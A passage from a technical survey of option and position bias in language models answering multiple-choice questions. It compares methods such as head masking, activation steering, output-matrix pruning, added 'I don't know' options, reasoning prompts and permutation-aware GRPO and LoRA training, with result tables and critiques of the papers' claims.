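They also compared two heads in layer 16 on film reviews, using a prompt with one positive and one negative example. One head gave most of its attention to whichever example came last. The other usually gave more attention to the example whose label matched the review, and this pattern alone would have been enough to classify 35 of 40 reviews correctly. A method that removes biased heads therefore has to distinguish between heads in the same layer.

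UniBias masks a component, setting its contribution to zero, when it meets three conditions on a set of sample questions:

1. The component is relevant to the labels, meaning that the sum of the logits it adds to them exceeds a threshold.
2. It favours some labels over others by more than a second threshold.
3. Its contribution hardly varies between questions.

The printed formula for the second condition adds up each label's difference from the average. That sum is always zero, so the formula presumably should use absolute values. For the third condition, the method divides the standard deviation of the contribution by its mean. Suppose one feed-forward vector has coefficients of 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.0 on four questions, and another has 0.5, 3.5, 0.2 and 3.8. Both average 2.0, but the ratio is 0.04 for the first and 0.83 for the second. The first adds nearly the same amount every time, like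 the extra 0.7 on A's logit in the moons example, so it is a candidate for masking. The second vector's contribution varies with the question, so removing it could remove useful information.

The method sets the thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that makes the average logits of the labels most even. It uses 20 labelled examples per class, but the labels serve only to balance the sample. About 40 unlabelled examples per class work as well if the classes are equally common. The goal is similar to that of batch calibration, and using unlabelled examples requires the same assumption that answers are evenly spread.

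The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 2 7B with one worked example per class, averaged over five sets of examples.

| Test | Labels | Original | Feed-forward vectors masked | Heads masked | Both masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 words | 87.2 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.5 |
| Question types | 6 words | 72.9 | 73.0 | 80.7 | 80.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | A–D | 51.9 | 51.9 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
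| MMLU | A–D | 41.7 | 42.6 | 44.7 | 44.8 |
| Average of 12 tests | | 67.1 | 68.4 | 69.7 | 70.5 |

On the two tests with lettered options, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, masking the heads alone achieved nearly the whole gain, but that gain was much smaller than on some tests with words as labels. For the 13-billion-parameter version, masking raised average accuracy across the 12 tests from 72.5% to 75.5%, but the increase was only 0.3 points on ARC-Challenge and 0.02 points on MMLU.

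Some heads met the conditions on many tasks. Masking the same eight heads of Llama 2 7B on six tests raised its average accuracy from 70.8% to 74.0%. Choosing masks separately for each test raised it to 74.8%. *UniBias* reports accuracy and how much it varies between prompts, but not how many answers still change when the options are reordered.

### Steering away from "always choose the first option"

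SteerFair, the method that Adila and colleagues propose, keeps every component but shifts the outputs of attention heads. It assumes that option bias follows simple rules, such as "always choose the first option", which a tester can imitate without knowing the right answers. It works as follows:

1. Take unlabelled questions and add an answer that follows the rule. For the first-option rule, rotate the options of each question and always answer with the one under A. Do the same for every other position, so that m options give m rules.
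2. Run the model on these demonstrations and record the output of each attention head at the last token.
3. For each head and each rule, use principal component analysis to find the first principal direction, the line along which the recorded vectors vary most.
4. Combine the m directions with QR decomposition. This keeps the first direction and removes from each later one any overlap with those before it, so that all of them are at right angles and have length one. Then average them.
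5. When the model answers a real question, subtract this average, multiplied by a strength α, from the head's output at the last token. Then rescale the result to the length it had before.

In a made-up example, a head's output has only two numbers. Its direction for the first-option rule is (1, 0), and its direction for the second-option rule is (0.6, 0.8). Removing the second direction's overlap with the first leaves (0, 0.8), which rescales to (0, 1). The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5). If the head's output on a real question is (3, 4) and α is 2, subtracting α times the average gives (2, 3). This shortens the output from 5 to 3.6, so the last step stretches it back to length 5, giving (2.77, 4.16). The output's direction changes slightly but its length doesn't, which limits how much the change disturbs later layers.

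SteerFair's procedure does not guarantee that the directions it finds represent the rules, so the case for it depends on its results. A principal direction has no built-in sign, so subtracting along it could move the output either way. Standard principal component analysis also begins by subtracting the average of the vectors, which removes whatever all demonstrations of a rule have in common.

Adila and colleagues tested the method on three models that answer questions about images. The ScienceQA dataset has lettered questions with two to five options. In Visual Genome Relation (VGR), the model judges whether a caption such as "the cow is eating the grass" fits a picture. They measured accuracy and its spread, which is the standard deviation across different placements of the correct answer or, on VGR, across the wordings "yes or no" and "no or yes". They compared the method with inference-time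 intervention (ITI), an earlier steering method that needs labelled answers to find its directions. Each table cell gives accuracy in percent, followed by the spread.

| Model and test | No steering | ITI, 100 labels | ITI, 500 labels | SteerFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 64.3 / 0.024 | 64.2 / 0.029 | 64.1 / 0.015 | 65.5 / 0.017 |
| IDEFICS, ScienceQA | 59.0 / 0.181 | 54.7 / 0.079 | 56.0 / 0.125 | 58.7 / 0.152 |
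| InstructBLIP, ScienceQA | 56.3 / 0.213 | 55.4 / 0.257 | 55.4 / 0.259 | 56.9 / 0.092 |
| LLaVA, VGR | 71.0 / 0.126 | 65.9 / 0.079 | 71.6 / 0.091 | 71.5 / 0.054 |
| IDEFICS, VGR | 52.6 / 0.151 | 52.2 / 0.286 | 50.5 / 0.051 | 52.1 / 0.060 |
| InstructBLIP, VGR | 51.4 / 0.242 | 50.3 / 0.303 | 50.3 / 0.172 | 50.3 / 0.006 |
| Average | 59.1 / 0.156 | 57.1 / 0.172 | 58.0 / 0.119 | 59.2 / 0.064 |

SteerFair cut the average spread by more than half and left average accuracy almost unchanged. The paper's abstract reports an advantage of 10.86 "accuracy points" over ITI with 100 labels. That figure matches the difference in average spread (0.172 for ITI, 0.064 for SteerFair), while average accuracy differs by only 2 points.

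The spread fell most for InstructBLIP on VGR, from 0.242 to 0.006, but this result is the least useful because the model did no better than guessing. Half the captions in the test are correct, and the model's accuracy was about 50% with and without steering. A model that answered "yes" to every question would also score 50% with both wordings and have a spread of zero. LLaVA's result on VGR is better evidence, because its spread fell from 0.126 to 0.054 while its accuracy stayed above 71%.

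Finding the directions needs no labels, but Adila and colleagues chose α and the number of heads by performance on labeled validation questions. With α set to 1 and all heads steered, InstructBLIP's spread on VGR was 0.203, only slightly better than without steering. LLaVA's spread was 0.023, lower than with the tuned settings, but its accuracy fell to 67.0%.

The effect was weaker on questions with more options. Adila and colleagues suspect that the averaging in step 4 is the cause. If m directions are at right angles to each other, their average has a component of only 1/m along each, so at the same α the intervention counters each rule half as strongly with four options as with two. More demonstrations did not help. The spread was lowest with 300 to 1,000 sample questions, and with larger samples the first principal direction captured a smaller share of the variation.

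### Editing the output matrix, or adding an option

In *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024) change the weights at the end of the network. Their method, Bias Node Pruning, starts with questions that the model answers correctly in some option orders and incorrectly in others. For each question, they average the model's internal vectors over the wrong orders and subtract the average over the right ones. The question's content is the same in both, so they treat the difference as a sign of selection bias. Averaging these differences over 32 questions gives one bias vector, b. Unlike SteerFair's demonstrations, these questions need known correct answers.

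In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this difference was largest in the last layers, which led the researchers to focus on the output matrix. The size of the difference is weak evidence about where the bias starts, because the residual stream tends to grow in magnitude from layer to layer.

They write the output matrix, W, with one row for each number in the final vector and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Setting a row to zero makes the model ignore that number when it computes the logits. To choose the rows, they give each row i the score

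score(i) = bᵢ × (sum of row i of W over all tokens)

and set the 32 highest-scoring rows to zero, or 128 in the case of the model Bloomz. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 such rows.

This score is a poor match for the problem. It measures how much the bias vector raises all logits together through one row, but raising all logits by the same amount does not change any probabilities. If the bias raised A and lowered B equally through a row, that row would score zero, although it could change the answer. If removing the chosen rows helps, the reason may therefore differ from the one implied by the formula.

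Their second method, auxiliary option injection, changes only the prompt. Choi and colleagues had found that letter preferences were stronger among wrong answers, and survey researchers know that offering "I don't know" can improve the quality of people's responses, so they add it to the list of options. The model's answer is still the most probable of the original options, even if "I don't know" is more probable. The table gives accuracy in percent with each method alone and with both.

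| Model and test | Original | Rows set to zero | "I don't know" added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, ARC-Challenge | 52.3 | 56.7 | 60.7 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3, MMLU-Redux | 41.8 | 43.1 | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3, CommonsenseQA | 65.4 | 66.6 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| Bloomz, ARC-Challenge | 43.9 | 46.8 | 48.9 | 48.8 |
| Bloomz, MMLU-Redux | 28.0 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 32.0 |
| Bloomz, CommonsenseQA | 58.5 | 61.4 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
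| Mistral, ARC-Challenge | 67.4 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 69.5 |
| Mistral, MMLU-Redux | 46.4 | 46.4 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Mistral, CommonsenseQA | 63.6 | 63.7 | 66.8 | 66.8 |

Pruning helped Llama-3 and Bloomz but made almost no difference to Mistral, which had the mildest bias. Adding an extra option helped more than pruning in eight of the nine cases, and it needs no access to the model's weights. The measures of bias also improved. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3's CKLD fell from 0.494 to 0.302 with pruning, 0.231 with the extra option and 0.124 with both.

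It is unclear why adding an option that is always discarded helps. If a model favours the last place in the list, the extra option may absorb that preference, so discarding it would remove some of the bias. This could apply to Llama-3, which favoured D on ARC-Challenge, but not to Bloomz, which favoured A. The option's wording also matters. When "I know the answer" replaced "I don't know", Mistral's accuracy on MMLU-Redux fell to 9.7%, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

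Part of Llama-3's bias may have come from how Choi and colleagues read its answers. They added the logits of two separate tokens, "A" with and without a space before it. This amounts to multiplying the two probabilities, so the token that the model hardly ever uses affects the result as much as the one it does use. Adding the probabilities would avoid this. In a separate test, they let the models write replies and chose the option that shared the most words with each reply. Read this way, unmodified Llama-3 scored 65.7% on ARC-Challenge, slightly more than with both remedies in the table, and its CKLD was only 0.007. Mistral did worse this way, with 55.2%.

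They used the same word matching to test the extra option on commercial models. Claude 3 Haiku's score rose from 65.3% to 71.4% on ARC-Challenge and from 36.4% to 47.0% on CommonsenseQA, but fell from 52.1% to 51.7% on MMLU-Redux. For the stronger Claude 3 Sonnet, the changes were between −0.3 and +2.1 points.

### Position directions in reward models

The same approach can apply to reward models, which give replies numerical scores. Developers use these scores to train chat models, so a reward model that gives higher scores to replies naming the first option could pass this bias on. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another* by having them score replies such as "The answer is B", with the correct option at each of the four positions in turn. All five favoured some positions over others.

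To remove the preference, they computed one direction for each position. They averaged the model's final-layer vectors over replies whose chosen option stood at that position, and subtracted the average over replies whose chosen option stood elsewhere. They then made the directions perpendicular to one another and removed each from the vector h of every new reply:

new h = h − (p · h) p

Here p is a vector of length one, and p · h measures how far h extends along it. This projection removes however much of p a particular reply contains, whereas SteerFair subtracts the same vector for every question. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions, which is the same quantity as balanced RStd, in percentage points before and after the projection.

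| Test | DeBERTa | Skywork-Llama-8B | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 → 4.3 | 7.6 → 7.7 | 10.8 → 7.9 | 7.8 → 6.4 | 17.2 → 16.0 |
| MMLU | 15.0 → 7.7 | 0.8 → 0.9 | 5.3 → 4.2 | 2.0 → 2.0 | 1.4 → 1.5 |
| PlausibleQA | 26.7 → 2.7 | 5.9 → 5.9 | 10.8 → 8.0 | 9.2 → 6.8 | 14.3 → 13.5 |
| BigBench | 19.8 → 10.9 | 3.8 → 3.8 | 6.1 → 7.5 | 2.4 → 2.2 | 6.1 → 6.9 |

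The projection removed most of the bias only in DeBERTa, an older and much weaker model. It removed at most about a quarter of the bias in the four stronger models, and none in Skywork-Llama-8B. The stronger models may not represent position along so few directions, or the directions found may have little effect on their scores.

The projection lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Most of the drop came from DeBERTa, which fell from 26.4% to 24.3%. No other model lost more than 0.7 points.

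Fein and colleagues also listed the options in a sentence, without letters, and compared accuracy when the correct option came first and when it came last. On mathematics questions, the projection reduced Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy gap from 24.3 to 19.1 points, although it had not helped the same model on lettered questions.

### Position signals when models write questions

Models also favour certain positions when they write multiple-choice questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2026) tested ten language models by asking them to write questions with four options and a marked answer. In questions on school subjects, Llama models most often put the correct answer at A, Qwen and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all the models put it at D too rarely.

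They then trained small classifiers on the models' internal vectors for the question text, which the model writes before the options. The classifiers predicted the position of the correct answer better than guessing or always naming the most common position. The position may therefore be determined, at least loosely, before the model writes the options. But the favoured positions also differed between school subjects, so the classifiers could have beaten these baselines partly by identifying the subject.

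Steering provides more direct evidence. Tang and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-3B on 200 questions whose answer was A. They subtracted the average vector for questions with answer A from the average for questions with answer B, and added a multiple of the difference at the second-to-last token of the question. In layer 13, this changed up to 22.2% of the answers to B. Random vectors of the same length changed 8–10%, so disturbing the activations alone accounts for less than half the effect.

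The direction evidently affected more than the position of the correct answer, because the intervention sometimes changed the question or its options too. In one case, the question stayed the same and its correct answer, ecology, moved from A to B as intended, but a new wrong option replaced one of the old ones. In another, a question about the world's largest desert became one about the largest continent, with Asia at B as the answer. A plain instruction to spread the correct answers evenly worked better for some models. On reading passages, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro showed almost no bias when given this instruction, but smaller models still struggled.

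### When a steered model stops choosing

Steering can also make a model choose "unknown" more often, which can improve a bias score without changing the preference that the score is supposed to measure. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, show this with BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Each question has three options: two that name people from different groups and one, such as "cannot be determined", that counts as "unknown". In ambiguous questions, the text does not settle the matter and "unknown" is correct. In the others, the text gives the answer. For ambiguous questions, the score is

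bias score = answer rate × (2 × stereotype share − 1)

The answer rate is the share of questions on which the model names a group, and the stereotype share is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. Suppose a model names a group on 90% of questions and 70% of those answers fit the stereotype. Its score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If steering lowers the answer rate to 50% and the stereotype share stays at 70%, the score falls to 0.20.

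Li and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B by removing the average difference between its activations for stereotyped and other answers. On questions about religion, the score for ambiguous items fell slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072, while the answer rate fell from 0.845 to 0.485. The score divided by the answer rate, which measures the preference for stereotyped answers when the model does answer, rose from 0.09 to 0.15. The ambiguous score fell in all 11 categories, but the score for questions with a definite answer, which excludes "unknown" responses, fell in only eight.

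In a separate check of 1,500 questions with a definite answer, steering changed the model's answer to "unknown" on 20.8% of them. The rate for ambiguous questions was 23.1%, so steering moved answers to "unknown" almost as often when that was wrong as when it was right.

If the options include "cannot be determined", a model can appear unbiased on measures of option bias without answering any question. A model that picks this option in every order has a flip rate of zero, and its answers fall evenly on all the letters over the cyclic orderings. Its skew is undefined because no question flips. A tester therefore also has to report accuracy and how often the model picks that option. Choi and colleagues avoid the problem by never accepting "I don't know" as the answer.

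The effect is not universal. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same kind of steering reduced the preference among answered questions in all six categories tested and barely changed the answer rate. Changes in the answer rate accounted for more than half of the change in score in 17% of the 99 combinations of model and settings, and the median share was 4%.

Li and colleagues also tried to design a better direction. They calculated how each option's logit responds to small changes in the activations, and used this to derive a direction that affects the choice between the two groups but, to a first approximation, leaves the logit of "unknown" unchanged. On Qwen2.5-7B, the original direction raised the rate of "unknown" answers by 7.1 percentage points and the new one lowered it by 0.5. Accuracy on a sample of MMLU also fell less, from 54.5% without steering to 53.8% with the new direction, compared with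 42.5% with the original. Versions without the condition on "unknown" did about as well, so most of the benefit came from using the logits' responses. On Llama-3.2-3B, where the original direction had little effect on the answer rate, the new one made the stereotype preference slightly worse.

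## Letting the model reason, reading its full answer, or retraining it

Prior correction, reordering and most internal edits keep the requirement that the model name a letter in its first token. Other researchers see that requirement as the problem. They think option bias is mainly a weakness of small or older models that have to answer before reasoning, so they expect better models, longer answers or further training to remove most of it.

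The moons example partly supports this view, because the extra 0.7 on A's logit mattered only while Saturn's lead was small. If the model first writes that Saturn has the most known moons, the letter beside Saturn will probably lead by far more than 0.7 when the model chooses a letter. But reasoning does not help if the preference has already influenced which option the model argues for.

### Step-by-step prompting in recent models

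*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (October 2026) covers eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4. The researchers placed every correct MMLU answer at A, then at B, C and D. They asked for a direct answer or added "Let's think step by step", each with and without five worked examples. The table gives the placement range in percentage points, with the models' separate thinking modes switched off.

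| Model | Direct | Direct, 5 examples | Step by step | Step by step, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

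Without examples, step-by-step prompting reduced the gap for six of the eight models. GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 1.6 to 3.4. With worked examples of reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 8.1 points, its largest, and no other model's exceeded 5.5.

The researchers conclude that larger models have less bias, but the direct answers support this only loosely, since Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4 both had larger gaps than Qwen3-8B. The examples in the prompt also affected the bias. With five examples, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. The researchers suggest that an uneven spread of correct letters among the examples may add to the bias.

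They repeated the step-by-step test without examples on translated questions, using 25 from each of the 57 subjects.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
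| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

A small gap in English is weak evidence of a small gap in other languages. GPT-5.2 varied by 20.8 points in Chinese, slightly more than Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-32B varied by 29.5 points in Arabic. Only DeepSeek-V4 stayed below four points in all five languages.

Some of the smallest gaps may be chance, because even an unbiased model will score slightly higher with the correct answer at one letter than at another. Each English score rests on about 14,000 questions and each score in another language on 1,425. If moving the correct answer from one letter to another changed whether the model was right on 10% of questions, equally often in each direction, the gap would average about 0.4 points in English and 1.2 in the other languages. In one test out of 20, it would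 exceed 0.7 points in English or 2.1 in another language. DeepSeek-V4's 1.6 points in Spanish and Qwen3-235B's 1.3 in Arabic are therefore compatible with no bias, but gaps of 20 points are too large to be chance.

### How much is known about thinking models

Developers train thinking models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* describes these models as "nearly immune" to position bias. For multiple-choice questions, the evidence comes from two models by one developer, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and the paper charts the results without printing the accuracy gaps between answer positions. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy was already nearly uniform across positions without thinking, so only DeepSeek-V3.2 had much bias for thinking to remove. Thinking also lowered DeepSeek-V4's accuracy, which the researchers attribute to overthinking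 simple questions.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* extends the evidence to eight thinking models. Its author, Bonmu Ku, shuffled the five options of each of 1,037 law-school admission questions once. The six larger models' accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. GPT-5 went from right to wrong on three questions and from wrong to right on two. No model chose some letters significantly more often than others.

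The other two models were small ones trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They also wrote full chains of reasoning, but that is evidently not enough to make answers stable, since shuffling the options changed whether they were right on 25% and 30% of questions. Gains and losses were about equal, and Ku attributes the changes to randomness. This is plausible, because even when the order stayed fixed, the two models gave the same answer five times in a row on only 35% and 45% of questions.

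As in Ku's test of prompt styles, most of the larger models scored too high for the test to show much. Switching off thinking lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 98.8% to 95.5% and Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 95.4%. Ku did not shuffle the options with thinking off, so the results do not show whether thinking made these models stable.

Some models released after GPT-5.2 also show option bias. Reversing the rating scale changed some of GPT-5.4's film ratings, and rotating the options changed GPT-6 Luna's answers somewhat more often than repeating the same prompt did.

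### What changed since 2023

Step-by-step prompting helped gpt-3.5-turbo much less. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that it lowered the model's RStd from 5.5 to 4.5 on MMLU but raised it from 3.3 to 3.4 on ARC-Challenge. RStd rose slightly above the baseline on both benchmarks, to 6.1 and 3.9, when they told the model that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them fairly. They concluded that simple prompting cannot remove the bias.

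The measures differ but can be roughly converted. The range of any four numbers is 2 to 2.8 times their standard deviation, so an RStd of 4.5 corresponds to a gap of about 9 to 13 points between the best and worst letters. In the 2026 test, no model had a gap above 5.1 points in English with the same kind of prompt.

Training is a more likely reason for the difference than model size. Developers now train models to reason, often with reinforcement learning, while gpt-3.5-turbo only followed an instruction to do so. Reasoning changed gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy by less than half a point on either test, so it gave the model little help in choosing between close options. Size alone cannot explain the difference, because even the very small Qwen3-1.7B went from 15.3 to 5.1 points. Neither study tests the training explanation directly.

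Reasoning can also strengthen the bias, at least on questions with no correct answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates position bias in economic choices, which depend on preferences such as risk aversion. The sign of the estimate gives the direction of the bias.

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 |
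| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 |

The bias grew in three models and changed direction in the fourth. The researchers suggest that the written reasoning may justify a choice that the order had already favoured. Reasoning about a factual question can produce an answer that overrides this preference, but reasoning about a matter of taste may not. All four models are small, so larger ones may behave differently.

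### First-token answers and written answers

If a chat model does not begin its reply with a letter, the first-token readout measures something the model would not have written. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, asked whether this mismatch makes models seem more biased than they are. They instructed four chat models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter, then compared the most probable first letter with the choice in the written reply. A classifier trained on hand-labelled replies extracted the written choice.

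They also shuffled the options four times and used entropy, in bits, to measure how much the content of the answers to each question varied. Four identical answers give 0, a three-to-one split gives 0.81, and an even split between two answers gives 1. Each pair of numbers in the table lists the first-token result, then the written-answer result.

| Model | Readouts disagree | Accuracy | Entropy under shuffling |
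|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2 / 53.6 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2 / 47.6 | 0.96 / 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9 / 43.1 | 1.04 / 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2 / 50.8 | 0.87 / 0.56 |

The more often the first-token readout disagreed with the written answer, the more accuracy it lost. The choice of readout made little difference for Mistral, which usually began with a letter as instructed. For Gemma and the smaller Llama, the written answers showed less option bias (a lower RStd) than first-token answers corrected with PriDe.

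Part of the problem is that the answer letter may not be the first token. Llama 2 begins its replies with a space, and Gemma often begins with "Answer:". Wang and colleagues therefore read the probabilities at the second token for Llama and the third for Gemma. This made the answers slightly more stable, but still less stable than the models' written answers.

Written answers were also unstable. Their entropy was between 0.52 and 0.68 bits for all four models, and shuffling the options affected them more than typos or swapped words in the question did. Reading the written answers brought the other three models close to Mistral's level, but Mistral was still far from stable.

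Written answers also let a model avoid the question. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in one MMLU subject, moral scenarios. Its accuracy was zero whichever letter was correct, which gave it a perfect but misleading RStd of zero. The low scores of the steered models that chose "unknown" were misleading in much the same way.

### Reinforcement learning across orders

Training can make order matter less even when the model answers directly. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and has its weights adjusted to make the better answers more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, samples several answers to one prompt and compares them with each other:

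advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two orders of the same question's options count as separate prompts, GRPO never compares answers across them. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) puts all orders of a question's options into one group.

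In an invented example of the effect, the model gives four answers for each of two orders of the options, earning 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. All four answers are right in the first order, and only one is right in the second.

| Answers | Reward | Advantage, separate groups | Advantage, one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order, right (4) | 1 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Second order, right (1) | 1 | 1.73 | 0.77 |
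| Second order, wrong (3) | −1 | −0.58 | −1.29 |

Putting both orders in one group more than doubles the penalty for wrong answers in the second order, because they are now also compared with the right answers in the first. It also weakens the reinforcement for the one right answer in the second order.

The method also adds a consistency reward. The model answers each four-option question eight times in each of five option orders: the four rotations and the reverse of the original order. An answer earns 1 if its content matches the most common content among all 40 answers, and −1 if it does not or if there is a tie. The total reward also includes 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus small terms for length and format.

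The total can reward agreement at the expense of accuracy. When the most common content is right, right answers earn 2 and wrong ones −2. When the most common content is wrong, answers with that content earn −1 + 1 = 0 and right answers earn 1 − 1 = 0, so the reward does not favour right answers over the most common wrong one.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models on MMLU's training questions, keeping only those that Llama answered differently when the options were reordered. For judging tasks, they trained on pairs of chatbot replies. They tested each multiple-choice question in all 24 option orders and each pair of replies in both orders. The table gives Llama's accuracy and then its consistency, in percent. For the first three tests, consistency is the average share of orders in which the model chose the option text it chose most often. For MT-Bench, where the model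 picks the better of two replies, it is the share of pairs for which the model picked the same reply in both orders.

| Training and prompt | GPQA | ARC-Challenge | TinyMMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct | 27.3 / 40.0 | 73.0 / 82.5 | 54.2 / 68.9 | 59.6 / 25.2 |
| None, reasoning | 24.5 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 84.2 | 62.4 / 74.3 | 68.7 / 68.2 |
| Permutation-aware, direct | 31.0 / 54.1 | 86.5 / 89.9 | 66.5 / 77.9 | 75.1 / 85.5 |
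| Ordinary GRPO, reasoning | 29.5 / 55.6 | 89.0 / 92.1 | 67.3 / 77.9 | 75.7 / 80.6 |
| Permutation-aware, reasoning | 32.1 / 57.2 | 89.3 / 92.9 | 67.9 / 81.9 | 77.6 / 88.0 |

Training made direct answers much more consistent, so the benefit does not depend on the model reasoning at test time. But the paper's main comparison is between the untrained model answering directly and the trained model answering with reasoning, so it overstates the gain from training by including the gain from reasoning. On MT-Bench, reasoning alone raised consistency from 25.2% to 68.2%.

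Ordinary GRPO with reasoning also came close to the permutation-aware version on most of these tests, trailing it by 0.8 to 7.4 points in consistency and at most 2.6 points in accuracy. The gap was larger for Qwen3-8B on GPQA, where consistency was 63.2% with ordinary GRPO and 72.4% with the permutation-aware version. Both changes to GRPO contributed on MT-Bench, where Llama's consistency rose from 80.6% to 83.1% with the consistency reward alone, 84.2% with the shared group alone and 88.0% with both.

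On GPQA, letting Llama reason without retraining it raised its consistency by nearly 14 points, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

Most of the work is in training, which needs correct answers and 40 written replies per question. Afterwards the model needs only one run per question, though reasoning makes each run longer. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also trained with all 24 option orders, which took nearly five times as much computation. The majority answer was then right on 77 of the 100 TinyMMLU questions, up from 75.

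### LoRA fine-tuning without an answer key

Guda and colleagues train models to be consistent without using labels for the right answers. They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to some of them. At rank 1, the addition to a weight matrix is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. For a matrix with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, that means training 6,000 numbers instead of nine million. The user can remove the addition for tasks other than multiple choice.

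Training minimises the sum of two terms:

loss = variation of each content's log-probability across orders + λ × entropy of the option probabilities

The first term is zero if each answer's content keeps the same probability in every order. A model could achieve this by giving all options equal probability, so the second term penalises evenly spread probabilities. Training used λ = 0.1, at most 24 orders per question and 64 unlabelled questions per pass. One run cost $6–9.

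The loss doesn't use the correct answer, so a model that always chose the longest option with full confidence would satisfy both terms perfectly. The results for Llama 3.2 3B show this risk. The last column gives the share of answers that changed when the options appeared in reverse order.

| Test | Accuracy, before → after (%) | Answers changed, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QASC | 48.9 → 95.1 | 65.4 → 12.6 |
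| ARC-Challenge | 51.8 → 53.4 | 51.7 → 13.7 |
| TeleQnA (telecommunications) | 45.4 → 38.3 | 55.7 → 33.1 |
| MedMCQA | 37.0 → 32.1 | 81.3 → 21.2 |

The answers became much more consistent on every test. Accuracy nearly doubled on QASC, where the model evidently had the information to answer but often failed to use it. It fell by five to seven points on the two tests where the model had been least accurate. Averaged over three models and four tests, training cut the share of changed answers by 52% and raised accuracy by 20%, both relative to the starting values. These averages don't show the losses, and they are uncertain because the paper's appendix gives two different accuracies, 55.9% and 75.5%, for the trained Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge.

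The reported transfer between tests is also doubtful. The summary table lists an average accuracy gain of 22% on the other three tests for Llama 3.2 trained on ARC-Challenge, but the detailed results show that this is the average for versions trained on each of those tests separately. The version trained on ARC-Challenge lost an average of 21%. On QASC, its accuracy fell from 48.9% to 24.0%, and the share of changed answers rose from 65.4% to 89.2%. The variance of its probabilities across orders, which the training is meant to reduce, still fell by more than half. This variance can be low when the probabilities are nearly equal, even if the leading option keeps changing.

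Transfer sometimes worked. Phi-2's accuracy on QASC rose from 15.8% to 92.7% after training on ARC-Challenge. Because transfer results varied so widely, a user would have to check accuracy on each new kind of question before relying on the trained addition.

### EMBER and a favourable option order

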